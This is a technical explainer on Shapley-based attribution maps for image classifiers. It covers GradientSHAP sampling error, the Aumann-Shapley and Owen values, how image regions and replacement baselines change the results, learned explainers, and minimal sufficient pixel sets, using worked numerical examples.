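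The optional noise comes from SmoothGrad, a technique that averages the maps of several noisy copies of a picture. With noise, the attributions explain the average score of the noisy copies, which may differ from the original picture's score. Users can also turn off step 5, but the result is then an average gradient, which doesn't add up to a difference in score.

Captum recommends supplying more than one baseline. With just one, GradientSHAP becomes a random estimate of integrated gradients, as *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (Mei and Lin, 2026) notes in comparing attribution methods for bank forecasts. In that case, evenly spaced points are usually more accurate than random ones. For example, for f = x₁ × x₂ at (1, 1) with the baseline (0, 0), the exact attribution to each input is 1/2. An evenly spaced sum with 200 points gives 0.5025, while 200 random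 draws give an estimate with a standard deviation of 0.02.

### Sampling error and completeness

Suppose we explain f = x₁ × x₂ at (1, 1) with two equally likely baselines, (0, 0) and (1, 0). The partial derivative for x₁ is x₂, and the partial derivative for x₂ is x₁.

From the baseline (0, 0), the blend at t is (t, t). x₁ and x₂ each differ from their baseline values by 1 and have a partial derivative of t, so a draw gives t to each, which averages to 1/2 over all t. From the baseline (1, 0), the blend is (1, t). x₁ gets 0 because its value is the same in the input and the baseline. x₂ differs by 1 and has a partial derivative of 1, so it gets 1. Averaging over the two baselines gives 1/4 for x₁ and 3/4 for x₂. These add up to the input's score of 1 minus the baselines' average score of 0.

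A finite number of draws only approximates these values:

| | Exact value | Standard deviation with 5 draws | Standard deviation with 200 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution of x₁ | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Attribution of x₂ | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Sum | 1 | 0.18 | 0.03 |

As with KernelSHAP, halving the standard deviation takes four times as many draws. Captum's default of five draws leaves an error more than half the size of x₁'s attribution, so it is only enough to test that the code runs.

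Erion and colleagues tested convergence on synthetic data with 1,000 cases and 60 features, comparing smaller samples with a calculation that used all 1,000 cases as baselines. The attributions had largely settled by 100 to 200 draws. They used 200 draws for their benchmarks and ImageNet maps, and 100 for maps of small pictures. For an image classifier, 200 is a reasonable starting point, but it may not be enough because the convergence test did not involve photographs.

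Unlike KernelSHAP, GradientSHAP doesn't force its values to add up to the correct total, so an incorrect total is a warning that the sample is too small. On request, Captum returns the discrepancy for each draw, which is the sum of that draw's attributions minus the change in score from its baseline to the picture. A single discrepancy can be large even when the method is working properly. In the example, the correct sum is 1, but a draw from (0, 0) has a sum of 2t, which can be anywhere between 0 and 2. The average discrepancy is therefore a better check.

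As with KernelSHAP, the total can be correct when the individual values are wrong. With five draws, there is about a 3% chance that all of them use the baseline (1, 0). Every draw then has the correct sum, but the map assigns 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂ instead of 1/4 and 3/4. Mei and Lin therefore also recommend calculating a standard error for each attribution, which is the standard deviation across draws divided by the square root of the number of draws. This wouldn't reveal the problem in the example either, because the five draws are identical, but repeating the calculation with new random draws almost certainly would.

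### The Aumann-Shapley value

As GradientSHAP takes more draws, its estimate approaches the Aumann-Shapley value averaged over the baselines. Economists have long used this value to divide the cost of a shared project. Each participant pays, per unit of its demand, the average marginal cost as all demands grow in proportion from zero to their final levels. For an image model, the inputs replace the demands and the model's score replaces the cost.

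Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, define Shapley values and expected gradients for the same set of baselines. Both add up to the model's score minus the average score of the baselines. The two methods therefore divide the same total, but they may divide it differently, as three functions with a baseline of (0, 0) show:

| Function and input | Score with neither input, only x₁, only x₂, both | Shapley values | Aumann-Shapley values |
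|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ × x₂ at (1, 1) | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| x₁² × x₂ at (1, 1) | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 2/3, 1/3 |
| min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 0 |

The coalition scores are identical in all three rows, so the Shapley values are too. The Aumann-Shapley values differ because they also depend on how the function behaves between the baseline and the input.

For x₁² × x₂, the point on the line at t is (t, t). The partial derivatives there are 2t² for x₁ and t² for x₂, which average 2/3 and 1/3 along the line. For min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of its two inputs, the point is (t, 3t). The smaller input is always x₁, so raising x₂ has no effect. The gradient is (1, 0) along the whole line, and x₁ gets the whole score.

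Sundararajan and Najmi also use the minimum of two inputs as an example, with the input (5, 1). They give its Shapley values as 2.5 and −1.5, but this must be an error, since their own definition gives 1/2 to each input. The score stays at 0 until both inputs are present, so whichever is added last gets the full 1, and each input is last in one of the two possible orders.

They also explain how to get from the Shapley value to the Aumann-Shapley value. Divide the change in each input into m equal steps, treat every step as a separate player, and calculate the Shapley values. Then add up the values of the steps that belong to the same input. As m grows, the random orders stay closer and closer to the straight line, and for a smooth function the result approaches integrated gradients. For x₁² × x₂, the share of x₁ works out at 2/3 − 1/(6m):

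| Steps per input | 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of x₁ | 0.500 | 0.583 | 0.650 | 0.665 |

With one step, a pixel is either at its baseline value or at its full value, as in KernelSHAP. With many steps, all the pixels move gradually from their baseline values to their full values, at about the same pace.

### Owen's multilinear extension

In 1972, the game theorist Guillermo Owen found a way to calculate Shapley values by integrating a gradient along a diagonal. Let each region i be visible with probability pᵢ, independently of the others. The expected score is then

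V(p₁, …, pₙ) = Σ v(S) × Π pᵢ × Π (1 − pⱼ)

where the sum runs over all coalitions S, the first product covers the regions in S, and the second covers the rest. This function is the multilinear extension of the game. "Multilinear" means that V is linear in each probability when the others stay fixed.

The partial derivative ∂V/∂pᵢ is the average change in score when region i appears and the others are visible at random. Owen showed that

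φ(i) = ∫₀¹ ∂V/∂pᵢ (t, …, t) dt

is exactly the Shapley value. To see why, give each region a random arrival time between 0 and 1, which makes all orders of arrival equally likely. When region i arrives at time t, each other region has already arrived with probability t. Averaging over all arrival times therefore gives the average over all orders.

In the three-region picture, A adds 0.6, or 0.3 if B and C are both already visible. Both are visible at time t with probability t², so A's average contribution at that time is 0.6 − 0.3t². Integrating this over t from 0 to 1 gives 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.50, which is the Shapley value of A.

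Integrated gradients apply the same integral to a different function. Let h(p₁, …, pₙ) be the network's score when each input i has the value bᵢ + pᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ), so that pᵢ now controls how far the input has moved from its baseline. By the chain rule, ∂h/∂pᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ, and therefore

IG(i) = ∫₀¹ ∂h/∂pᵢ (t, …, t) dt

The functions h and V have the same value whenever every pᵢ is 0 or 1, because both then give the score of a coalition. They can differ for values in between. With a black baseline and every pᵢ at 0.5, h is the score of the picture at half brightness, while V is the average score of pictures in which each pixel is either unchanged or black, with equal probability. A classifier may recognise a dog easily in the dimmed picture and not at all in the pictures with random black pixels.

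### When the two values agree

For a single baseline, the difference between the two values is

IG(i) − φ(i) = ∫₀¹ [ ∂h/∂pᵢ (t, …, t) − ∂V/∂pᵢ (t, …, t) ] dt

They agree if this integral is zero for every input. With several baselines, it only has to average out to zero across them.

If the network's score is multilinear between the baseline and the picture, h equals V everywhere, so the two values are the same. Linear models and products such as x₁ × x₂ are multilinear. The values also agree if the score is a sum of functions of single inputs, even if those functions are nonlinear, because both values for an input then equal the change in that input's function.

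If h is a polynomial, it is a sum of terms such as p₁² × p₂. The Aumann-Shapley value divides each term in proportion to the powers, so p₁ gets 2/3 of this one and p₂ gets 1/3. The Shapley value divides each term equally among the inputs it contains, whatever their powers. The two methods therefore divide a term the same way only if all its inputs have the same power.

Sundararajan and Najmi give an example with several such terms, the function (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1) with a baseline of zero. Expanding it gives 125p₁³ + 75p₁²p₂ + 15p₁p₂² + p₂³. x₁ gets an Aumann-Shapley value of 125 + 50 + 5 = 180 and a Shapley value of 125 + 37.5 + 7.5 = 170. The corresponding values for x₂ are 36 and 46.

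Grouping pixels into regions can make the two methods disagree. Suppose the score is the product of three pixels that are all 1, with a baseline of zero. Both methods give each pixel 1/3. If the first two pixels form a region, the score becomes p₁² × p₂, where p₁ is the shared value of the region's two pixels and p₂ is the value of the third pixel. The region's Aumann-Shapley value is 2/3, the sum of its pixels' values. Its Shapley value is 1/2, because there are only two players and the score is zero unless both are present. A pixel-level GradientSHAP map can therefore differ from a region-level KernelSHAP map even for a model on which the methods agree pixel by pixel.

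Image classifiers generally don't meet any of these conditions. ReLU units can compute a minimum, since min(x₁, x₂) = x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and the final step that turns scores into probabilities adds curvature.

According to Captum's *attribution algorithms* page, GradientSHAP approximates SHAP values if the features are independent and the explanation model is linear between the inputs and the baselines. But SHAP's explanation model is always a linear sum, so the second condition is meaningful only if it applies to the network. A linear network is sufficient but not necessary, as the product x₁ × x₂ shows. Independence matters only if v(S) is the average score over cases that share the visible features. Sundararajan and Najmi proved that, for independent features, this definition gives the same attributions as averaging over random baselines.

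### The case for each value

Sundararajan and colleagues relied on axioms because they found no experiment that could show which attributions were right. For example, if blanking out the highest-ranked pixels barely changes the score, the attributions may be wrong, or the model may be behaving oddly on unnatural images.

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" argues for integrated gradients by building on earlier work on cost sharing. According to the paper, that work established that only methods based on a path from baseline to input satisfy a set of basic axioms, including completeness. The paper then proves that the straight line is the only single path that always treats symmetric inputs equally. However, it acknowledges that averaging over several paths gives other methods with the same properties, including the Shapley value. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value give different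 answers for min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), and the paper calls a preference for either "somewhat subjective".

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that other researchers found counterexamples to the 2017 uniqueness claims. In response, the paper gives four new sets of axioms, each of which singles out integrated gradients within a class of methods. These results favour integrated gradients only if one accepts the extra axioms.

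Sundararajan and Najmi identify the axioms that distinguish the Shapley value from integrated gradients. For inputs that vary continuously, infinitely many methods satisfy the four standard Shapley axioms. Both of these methods do, and neither method's results depend on the units of the inputs. Adding proportionality as an axiom leaves only integrated gradients, while adding demand monotonicity instead leaves only the Shapley value, though both results also require some technical conditions.

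Proportionality requires each input's share to be proportional to its value when the score depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1), integrated gradients assign 180 to x₁ and 36 to x₂, which is 36 per unit for both. The Shapley values are 170 and 46, or 34 per unit for x₁ and 46 for x₂, even though a unit of either input adds the same amount to the sum.

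Demand monotonicity requires that if raising an input never lowers the score, raising it must not reduce that input's share of the credit. Integrated gradients can violate it badly. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), x₁ gets the whole score of 1. Raising x₁ to 4 increases the score to 3, but x₂ is now the smaller input, so it gets all 3 and x₁ gets nothing. The same change raises the Shapley value of x₁ from 0.5 to 1.5. With integrated gradients, all the credit moves from x₁ to x₂ at once as x₁ passes 3.

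Gradients have practical advantages. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a 100 × 100 picture has 10,000 pixels, so revealing them one at a time in a single random order takes 10,000 runs of the network. They also suspect that pictures with missing pixels could produce misleading attributions because such pictures look so unlike the training data. With a black baseline, the straight line from the baseline to the picture avoids this problem because it contains only dimmer versions of the picture. This advantage is weaker when GradientSHAP uses photographs as baselines, since a blend of two photographs looks like a double exposure, which is also unlike most training pictures.

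Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value*, object that the straight-line path skips the coalitions and may give inaccurate attributions for individual features. This criticism is correct if the goal is to compute Shapley values, but it assumes that the Shapley value is the right standard. They instead average integrated gradients over baselines in which random patches of the picture are already visible. They acknowledge that this is still an approximation, because it uses only some of the coalitions and estimates each contribution with a gradient path.

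The Aumann-Shapley value suits questions about gradual changes in pixel values, because it describes how the score builds up as the whole picture fades in from the baseline. It is less suitable for questions about hiding pixels. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), GradientSHAP attributes zero to x₂, yet replacing x₂ with its baseline value reduces the score from 1 to 0. A pixel with no attribution in a GradientSHAP map may therefore be essential to the classification.

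## How do image regions and replacement pixels change the result?

The Shapley formula divides a score among players, but the user must define the players and choose what the model receives when some are missing. For an image, this means deciding which pixels to show or hide together and what to replace the hidden ones with. Software libraries have defaults for both choices, but some defaults produce maps that mean very little.

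### One player for every number

A 224 × 224 colour image consists of 150,528 numbers. Captum's *KernelShap* treats each number as a separate feature unless the user groups them, so the red, green and blue values of one pixel count as three features. The default number of classifier runs is 25 in the function's signature but 50 in the text below it.

The regression has a constant and one coefficient for each feature, which makes 150,529 unknowns. Each run of the classifier provides one equation. With 25 equations, infinitely many sets of values match all the scores exactly, and the same would be true with 50.

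Suppose, for example, that the only run of the three-region picture besides the full picture and the baseline shows A alone. The fit then requires a = 0.6 and a + b + c = 0.9, so b and c must add up to 0.3. The pairs (0.2, 0.1), (0.3, 0) and (1, −0.7) fit equally well. Regression software often chooses the solution with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, which here sets b and c to 0.15 each.

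For the full image, that rule gives each number a value that depends only on which random coalitions included it. Two numbers that were in the same coalitions get the same value, even if one belongs to the dog's eye and the other to the sky, so the map mostly reflects the random draws.

With 25 runs, KernelSHAP can identify the values of at most 24 regions, and interactions between regions can still make those values inaccurate. It would need at least 150,529 runs to identify 150,528 separate values for the colour image, and the least-squares equations would fill a table with about 23 billion entries. Captum therefore recommends grouping the inputs into "a small number of interpretable features", such as superpixels. Its example uses 200 runs for an input of 16 numbers. At that ratio, the colour image would need about 1.9 million runs.

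PnPXAI is another library for PyTorch models. Its *KernelShap* groups pixels into segments by default but also uses 25 runs, which is too few when the segmentation returns more than 24 regions.

KernelSHAP can do badly even on small images if every pixel is a player. *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation* (2022) compared it with integrated gradients on 784-pixel images of handwritten digits and clothing. KernelSHAP's faithfulness score for the 200 highest-ranked pixels was 67% on the digits and 52% on the clothing, compared with 99% and 93% for integrated gradients.

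### Grids and segmentation algorithms

The simplest way to group pixels is with a grid. A 7 × 7 grid divides a 224 × 224 image into 49 squares of 32 × 32 pixels. The squares don't follow the outlines of objects in the picture, so one square may contain half an ear and some grass.

Segmentation algorithms divide an image into superpixels, which are groups of pixels designed to follow visible boundaries. *A Super-pixel-based Approach to the Stable Interpretation of Neural Networks* (2024) describes four common algorithms. SLIC clusters pixels by colour and position. Felzenszwalb's method treats pixels as points in a graph and groups them with a minimum spanning tree. Quickshift finds dense clusters of similar pixels, and Compact Watershed treats the image as a landscape and floods it from the low points. The pixels in a superpixel usually belong to the same object, but the classifier may not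 respond to the same boundaries.

The choice of superpixel algorithm can change which parts of an image appear important. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (Schallner, Rabold and colleagues, 2019) tested all four on biological images and found that the areas LIME selected varied strongly. Compact Watershed agreed best with areas that a person had marked, and Quickshift agreed least. But agreement with a person is weak evidence that an explanation is correct, because the classifier may have used other parts of the image.

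Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality More Than the Choice of Perturbation-based XAI Method*, separated the effect of segmentation from that of the attribution formula. They explained the predictions of three networks on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, using a 7 × 7 grid or SLIC with 49 starting points. To score a map, they hid pixels in ten steps, once from the least important upwards and once from the most important downwards. The score is the difference between the model's average confidence in the two cases, so higher is better:

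| Regions | Average drop when hidden | LIME | SHAP | Average score when visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 14.9% | 15.0% | 14.6% | 15.8% |
| SLIC | 17.1% | 17.4% | 17.5% | 18.0% |

Replacing the grid with SLIC raised SHAP's score by 2.9 points, while the formulas' scores in either row differ by at most 1.2 points. The result is better evidence about segmentation than about KernelSHAP. Pihlgren and Främling describe a regression that multiplies each equation's score and mask by the kernel weight, which in effect squares the weight, but leaves the constant unscaled. The coefficients therefore need not approach the Shapley values.

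### Merging regions changes the game

Using larger regions makes the map coarser and can also change how much credit the other regions get. Suppose we merge B and C in the three-region picture. A alone scores 0.6, the merged region alone also scores 0.6, and the two together score 0.9, so each gets 0.45. Before the merge, A had 0.50 and B and C had 0.40 between them. A's credit falls by 0.05, although neither A nor the model has changed.

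This happens because the three-way interaction of −0.3 is divided equally among the players. A's share is a third with three players but half with two, so its value in the two-player case is 0.6 − 0.15 = 0.45.

The effect can be much larger. Suppose a classifier recognises a dog only if the head and the whole body are visible. If the head and body are two regions, each gets half the score. If the segmentation cuts the body into nine pieces, each of the ten regions gets a tenth, so the body's total share rises from 1/2 to 9/10. The shares are the same if any one of the ten regions is enough for the classifier to recognise the dog. An area can therefore gain credit just because the algorithm cuts it into more pieces. A merged region is guaranteed to get the sum of its parts' values only when regions don't interact.

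### SHAP's hierarchy of regions

SHAP has a separate tool for images, PartitionExplainer, which does not use one fixed set of regions. It cuts the image in half along its longer side, cuts each half the same way, and can continue down to single pixels. This produces a tree of nested rectangles.

The tool returns Owen values, which Guillermo Owen devised for games whose players belong to groups. They are averages over only those orders in which the members of each group arrive together. If B and C form a group, two of the six orders drop out because A arrives between them. Averaging the other four gives different values from the Shapley rule:

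| | A | B | C | B and C together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, three regions | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Shapley values, B and C merged | 0.45 | – | – | 0.45 |
| Owen values, B and C grouped | 0.45 | 0.275 | 0.175 | 0.45 |

The group gets the same credit as it would as a single region, and the method then divides this credit between B and C. For linear models, Owen and Shapley values are identical. For other models, the values depend on the tree, so PartitionExplainer and KernelSHAP can give different answers even with unlimited computation. (Owen's original value has only one level of groups. A contributor on GitHub argues that the correct name for SHAP's deeper version is the Winter value.)

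The hierarchy greatly reduces the number of coalitions. By the recurrence in *ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026), a complete tree with 16 regions takes about 170 model runs, compared with 65,536 for exact Shapley values. The number of runs still grows with the square of the number of regions, so the software usually works within a limit. According to *ShapBPT*, it keeps splitting the region with the largest total value until it reaches that limit. A region whose positive and negative parts cancel out may therefore remain whole.

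Straight cuts often run through objects, and following an outline with rectangles takes many splits. ShapBPT instead builds the tree from the pixels upwards, repeatedly merging neighbouring areas with similar colours. Rashid and colleagues tested both trees on an artificial model that returns the visible fraction of an object's pixels. The correct answer is therefore the object's outline, and ShapBPT followed it better at every budget they tried. Because the model is linear, exact computation would give the same values with both trees, so ShapBPT's advantage comes entirely from using the budget better.

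For a real network, ResNet50, the result was less clear. ShapBPT's maps matched the objects' outlines better and had better deletion scores, but SHAP's rectangular tree had slightly better insertion scores. Twenty people ranked maps from four methods by how helpful they were, and put ShapBPT first in 51% of cases and the rectangular tree first in 6%. People may prefer a map with clean outlines whether or not it describes the model correctly.

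### Black, grey, blurred and sampled pixels

Captum replaces hidden inputs with zero by default. The colour that zero represents depends on the preprocessing. The standard classifiers in Torchvision, PyTorch's image library, expect images with ImageNet's mean colour subtracted, so zero is a uniform grey. SHAP lets the user replace hidden pixels with a fixed value, a blurred copy of the image, or inpainting, which fills a hole using the pixels around it.

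A baseline of one colour makes both KernelSHAP and GradientSHAP blind to that colour. Consider a model that detects a dark pixel x₁ next to a light pixel x₂, with the score f = x₂ × (1 − x₁), where 0 is black and 1 is white. The picture has x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, so its score is 1. With a black baseline, x₁ already has its baseline value, so GradientSHAP gives it nothing:

| Baseline | Score of the baseline | Attribution of the dark pixel x₁ | Attribution of the light pixel x₂ |
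|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| White (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mid-grey (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

The dark pixel is essential, since making it white would reduce the score to 0. Its value in the first row is zero only because replacing black with black has no effect. KernelSHAP gives the same values here because the function is multilinear. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows this effect of a black baseline in a photograph of a killer whale, where integrated gradients did not highlight the black parts of the animal.

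Baselines can also vary from pixel to pixel, but each kind has a drawback. A blurred copy differs little from the picture in smooth areas, so the map favours edges and fine detail. The image furthest from the original differs from it at every pixel, which avoids blind spots, but it contains a lot of information about the original. Random noise can match some pixels by chance, which leaves gaps in the map unless the user averages over many draws. Training images are realistic baselines, but averaging over them takes more draws than using a single baseline.

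Blur is also a problem for KernelSHAP because the replacement pixels are computed from the pixels they are supposed to hide. The classifier may still give a blurred dog a high score for "dog", and this high baseline score leaves less of the prediction to divide among the regions.

### Unrealistic images

A picture with grey holes is unlike anything in most training sets, so the score may fall because the picture is strange as well as because content is missing. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) measured how much each of 11 baselines reduced the network's outputs and how far the network's internal representation of the masked picture was from that of the nearest ordinary image. Among the existing baselines, those that removed more information also produced less familiar images.

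For most baselines, the network also predicted some class confidently when the whole picture was replaced. A black or grey image that looks empty to a person can therefore contain evidence for a class. Picard and colleagues instead computed a baseline image for each network that brought the activations just before its final layer close to zero. These images removed more information than the existing baselines and were closer to ordinary images.

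GradientSHAP has a related problem, even though it never masks parts of the image. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the first part of a straight line from a black baseline to the image lies outside the training data. Training doesn't constrain the gradients there, but they still count towards the average.

### Independent and conditional replacement

KernelSHAP can average the score over many replacements instead of using one fixed baseline. The user can draw them independently of the visible pixels, for instance by pasting in the same area from random training photographs. A model of natural images can also generate conditional replacements, which fill each hole with content that fits the visible pixels.

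Suppose two neighbouring pixels always have the same value, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a model returns the value of the first pixel and ignores the second. The picture has both pixels at 1:

| Replacement | Score with neither pixel visible | Only the first | Only the second | Both | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5, 0 |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25, 0.25 |

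Independent replacement correctly shows that the model ignores the second pixel, but half the time it tests the model on unequal pixels, which never occur in the data. Conditional replacement uses only realistic pairs, but it gives the second pixel half the credit because that pixel is enough to infer the first. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated, so this difference can affect the whole map.

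KernelSHAP normally assumes that features are independent. Aas, Jullum and Løland extended it to dependent features, according to the *general usage* guide for the R package shapr. For images, inpainting is only a rough substitute for conditional replacement, because it fills each hole with one guess instead of averaging over all the plausible ways to fill it.

Realistic replacements can also hide what a model relies on. Picard and colleagues give the example of a classifier that responds only to the snow in an image of a husky. If an inpainting model fills a masked patch of snow with more snow, the score stays the same and the patch seems unimportant. If it replaces the dog with snow, it adds evidence for the class. A grey patch would look less natural but would remove the snow.

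The right replacement therefore depends on the question. Independent replacement or a fixed baseline is more suitable for finding which pixels the model uses in its calculation. If the question is which pixels are informative about the prediction in ordinary photographs, conditional replacement is more suitable, provided the model that fills in the removed pixels is good.

### Measured effects of the baseline

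Sturmfels and colleagues compared baselines for integrated gradients on 1,000 correctly classified photographs by removing the highest-ranked pixels and recording how quickly the network's output fell. Training images and uniform noise did better than most other baselines. The blurred baseline also did well, especially when the test removed pixels by blurring them. When the researchers instead removed a box around the centre of the attribution map, all the baselines did about equally well and only slightly better than random maps. The researchers did not name a best baseline.

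A more recent test found a large effect. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports the insertion score minus the deletion score for 500 ImageNet images and the network ResNet18. GIG and SIG are variants of integrated gradients that follow different paths from the baseline to the picture:

| Baseline | Integrated gradients | GIG | SIG |
|---|---|---|---|
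| Zero | 0.156 | 0.254 | 0.345 |
| Mean colour | 0.272 | 0.332 | 0.325 |
| Blur | 0.304 | 0.288 | 0.314 |

Changing the baseline from zero to blur nearly doubled the score of integrated gradients. The method did much worse than GIG with a zero baseline but slightly better with blur, so a comparison that uses only one baseline can give a misleading ranking.

Insertion and deletion tests also need a baseline, because they must replace missing pixels with something. Picard and colleagues kept the maps the same and changed only the replacement used in the deletion test, and the ranking of more than 15 attribution methods changed considerably. They proved that this can happen even for a linear model, where integrated gradients give the best possible order of deletion if zeros replace the deleted pixels, but the plain gradient does if the test adds uniform noise. Tests like these can show that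 the baseline matters, but not which baseline is right.

A specialised field may have its own suitable baseline. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) uses patches from tumour-free slides as the baseline when explaining why a classifier finds a tumour in a microscope slide. The map then shows what distinguishes this slide from healthy tissue, which is more specific than showing why its score differs from that of a blank image.

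### Learned explainers

The cost of KernelSHAP encourages users to choose few regions and a single baseline. One way to reduce it is to train a second neural network that takes in a picture and directly outputs estimates of its Shapley values. Training is expensive, but each new map then takes very little time. *FastSHAP* (2021) reports these times in minutes for two sets of pictures, the small images of CIFAR-10 and the photographs of Imagenette:

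| | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|
| Training FastSHAP | 694 | 146 |
| 1,000 maps with FastSHAP | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 maps with KernelSHAP | 454 | 1,090 |
| 1,000 maps with integrated gradients | 0.91 | 0.92 |

On Imagenette, KernelSHAP took about 65 seconds per picture and FastSHAP about 2 milliseconds. Including training, FastSHAP takes less total time than KernelSHAP after about 135 pictures on Imagenette and about 1,530 on CIFAR-10. It would take about 166,000 Imagenette pictures for FastSHAP to save time over integrated gradients, which need no training.

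*Fast Shapley Value Estimation* (2023) tested FastSHAP's maps on CIFAR-10 against GradCAM, a method that highlights areas using a network's internal activations. FastSHAP ranked the pixels better on both scores used. Its insertion score was 0.748 against GradCAM's 0.563 (higher is better), and its deletion score was −0.133 against −0.075 (lower is better). These scores don't measure how close FastSHAP's values were to the exact Shapley values. A user who doubts a KernelSHAP map can run more coalitions to reduce its error, but running FastSHAP again on the same picture doesn't reduce its error.

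*Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (2022) applies the idea to vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches before processing it. A typical model uses 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels, which can serve directly as the players. They form about 10⁵⁹ coalitions, far too many to calculate Shapley values exactly.

### KernelSHAP for three-dimensional scans

Reusing earlier calculations can also save time. *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation* (Brioso, Sichili and colleagues, 2026) explains a network that marks lymph nodes and the spleen in CT scans. The network processes a scan in overlapping blocks. The researchers consider only the part of the scan that can affect the area of interest, and they store the network's output for every block of the original scan. If a coalition leaves a block unchanged, they reuse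 the stored output. They give hidden parts the density of air.

They compared whole organs, regular blocks of tissue, and blocks cut along organ boundaries, on eight scans. The separation score below is the normalised gap between hiding the least and the most important parts first, where higher is better. "Original area" measures support for the area that the network marked in the unaltered scan, and "new areas" measures its tendency to mark additional areas when parts are hidden:

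| | Whole organs | Regular blocks | Blocks cut along organs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalitions | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Share of block outputs reused | 32% | 15% | 30% |
| Time per explanation | 1 h 2 min | 2 h 32 min | 2 h 3 min |
| Separation score, original area | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Separation score, new areas | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.67 |

Regular blocks score highest for the original area, but Brioso and colleagues warn against concluding that they give the best explanations. Some of these blocks contain the lymph nodes or spleen, and hiding the target makes the network fail to find it. The organ-based regions are more informative about which surrounding anatomy the network uses.

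Each explanation that used whole organs as regions had only about nine of them, and nine regions form 512 coalitions. Running the model once on each coalition would have given exact Shapley values with about half as many runs as the 1,000 used for sampling. The other two ways of dividing the scans typically produced several hundred regions, so sampling was unavoidable. Brioso and colleagues call their findings preliminary because they tested only eight scans and did not ask clinicians whether the maps were useful.

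## What is a minimal sufficient set of pixels, and how is one found?

A minimal sufficient set is a group of pixels that is enough on its own for the model to return its original classification and contains no superfluous pixels. The search for one uses masked pictures, as KernelSHAP does, so the result also depends on the regions and the baseline. For each masked picture, the search usually checks only whether the class stays the same. It returns a set of pixels instead of a number for every pixel.

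### Sufficiency and minimality

Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, define an explanation as a set S of pixels that meets two conditions:

- Sufficiency: if the pixels in S are visible and the baseline covers all others, the model returns the same class as for the whole picture.
- Minimality: no proper subset of S is sufficient.

Suppose the model classifies the three-region picture as "dog" whenever the score for that class is at least 0.5:

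| Visible regions | none | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Sufficient | no | yes | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Five coalitions are sufficient, but only {A} and {B, C} are minimal. {A, B} isn't minimal because A is enough without B. This picture therefore has two minimal sufficient explanations that share no region.

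A minimal set need not be the smallest one. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) calls a sufficient set "subset-minimal" if none of its proper subsets is sufficient, and "cardinally minimal" if no sufficient set has fewer elements. {B, C} is only subset-minimal, while {A} is both.

The definition also allows an empty set, which is the only minimal set if the model gives the baseline alone the same class as the picture. This can easily happen when the class means that something is absent, as when a classifier labels a black image "no tumour". Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, consider sufficient sets less informative for scans that the model classifies as healthy, since there is no tumour for the masking to locate.

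### Fixed, arbitrary and random replacements

A set of pixels that is sufficient when the hidden pixels are replaced with black may not be sufficient when they are replaced with grey. Some researchers therefore require the predicted class to stay the same under more than one replacement.

The strictest version requires the class to stay the same for every replacement of the hidden pixels within a given range. Bassan and colleagues define the range as all images within a chosen distance of the original. Researchers who study logic-based explanations often include every possible value of the hidden inputs, and in that case they call a subset-minimal set an abductive explanation.

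A more lenient version requires only that the predicted class stay the same with high probability when the hidden pixels take random values. Anchors (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) searches for such sets and presents each one as a rule of the form "if these features have these values, the model nearly always returns this class."

An example shows how much the choice matters. A model adds up the values of three pixels, where 0 is black and 1 is white, and returns "bright" if the total is at least 1.5. All three pixels of the picture are white.

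| Replacement for hidden pixels | Visible pixels needed |
|---|---|
| Black (0) | 2 |
| Dark grey (0.25) | 1 |
| Any values from 0.5 to 1 | 0 |
| Any values from 0 to 1 | 2 |
| Random values from 0 to 1, "bright" at least 80% of the time | 1 |
| Random values from 0 to 1, "bright" at least 95% of the time | 2 |

With one pixel visible, the model returns "bright" unless the two random values add up to less than 0.5. This happens with probability 1/8, so one pixel is enough for a threshold of 80% but not for 95%.

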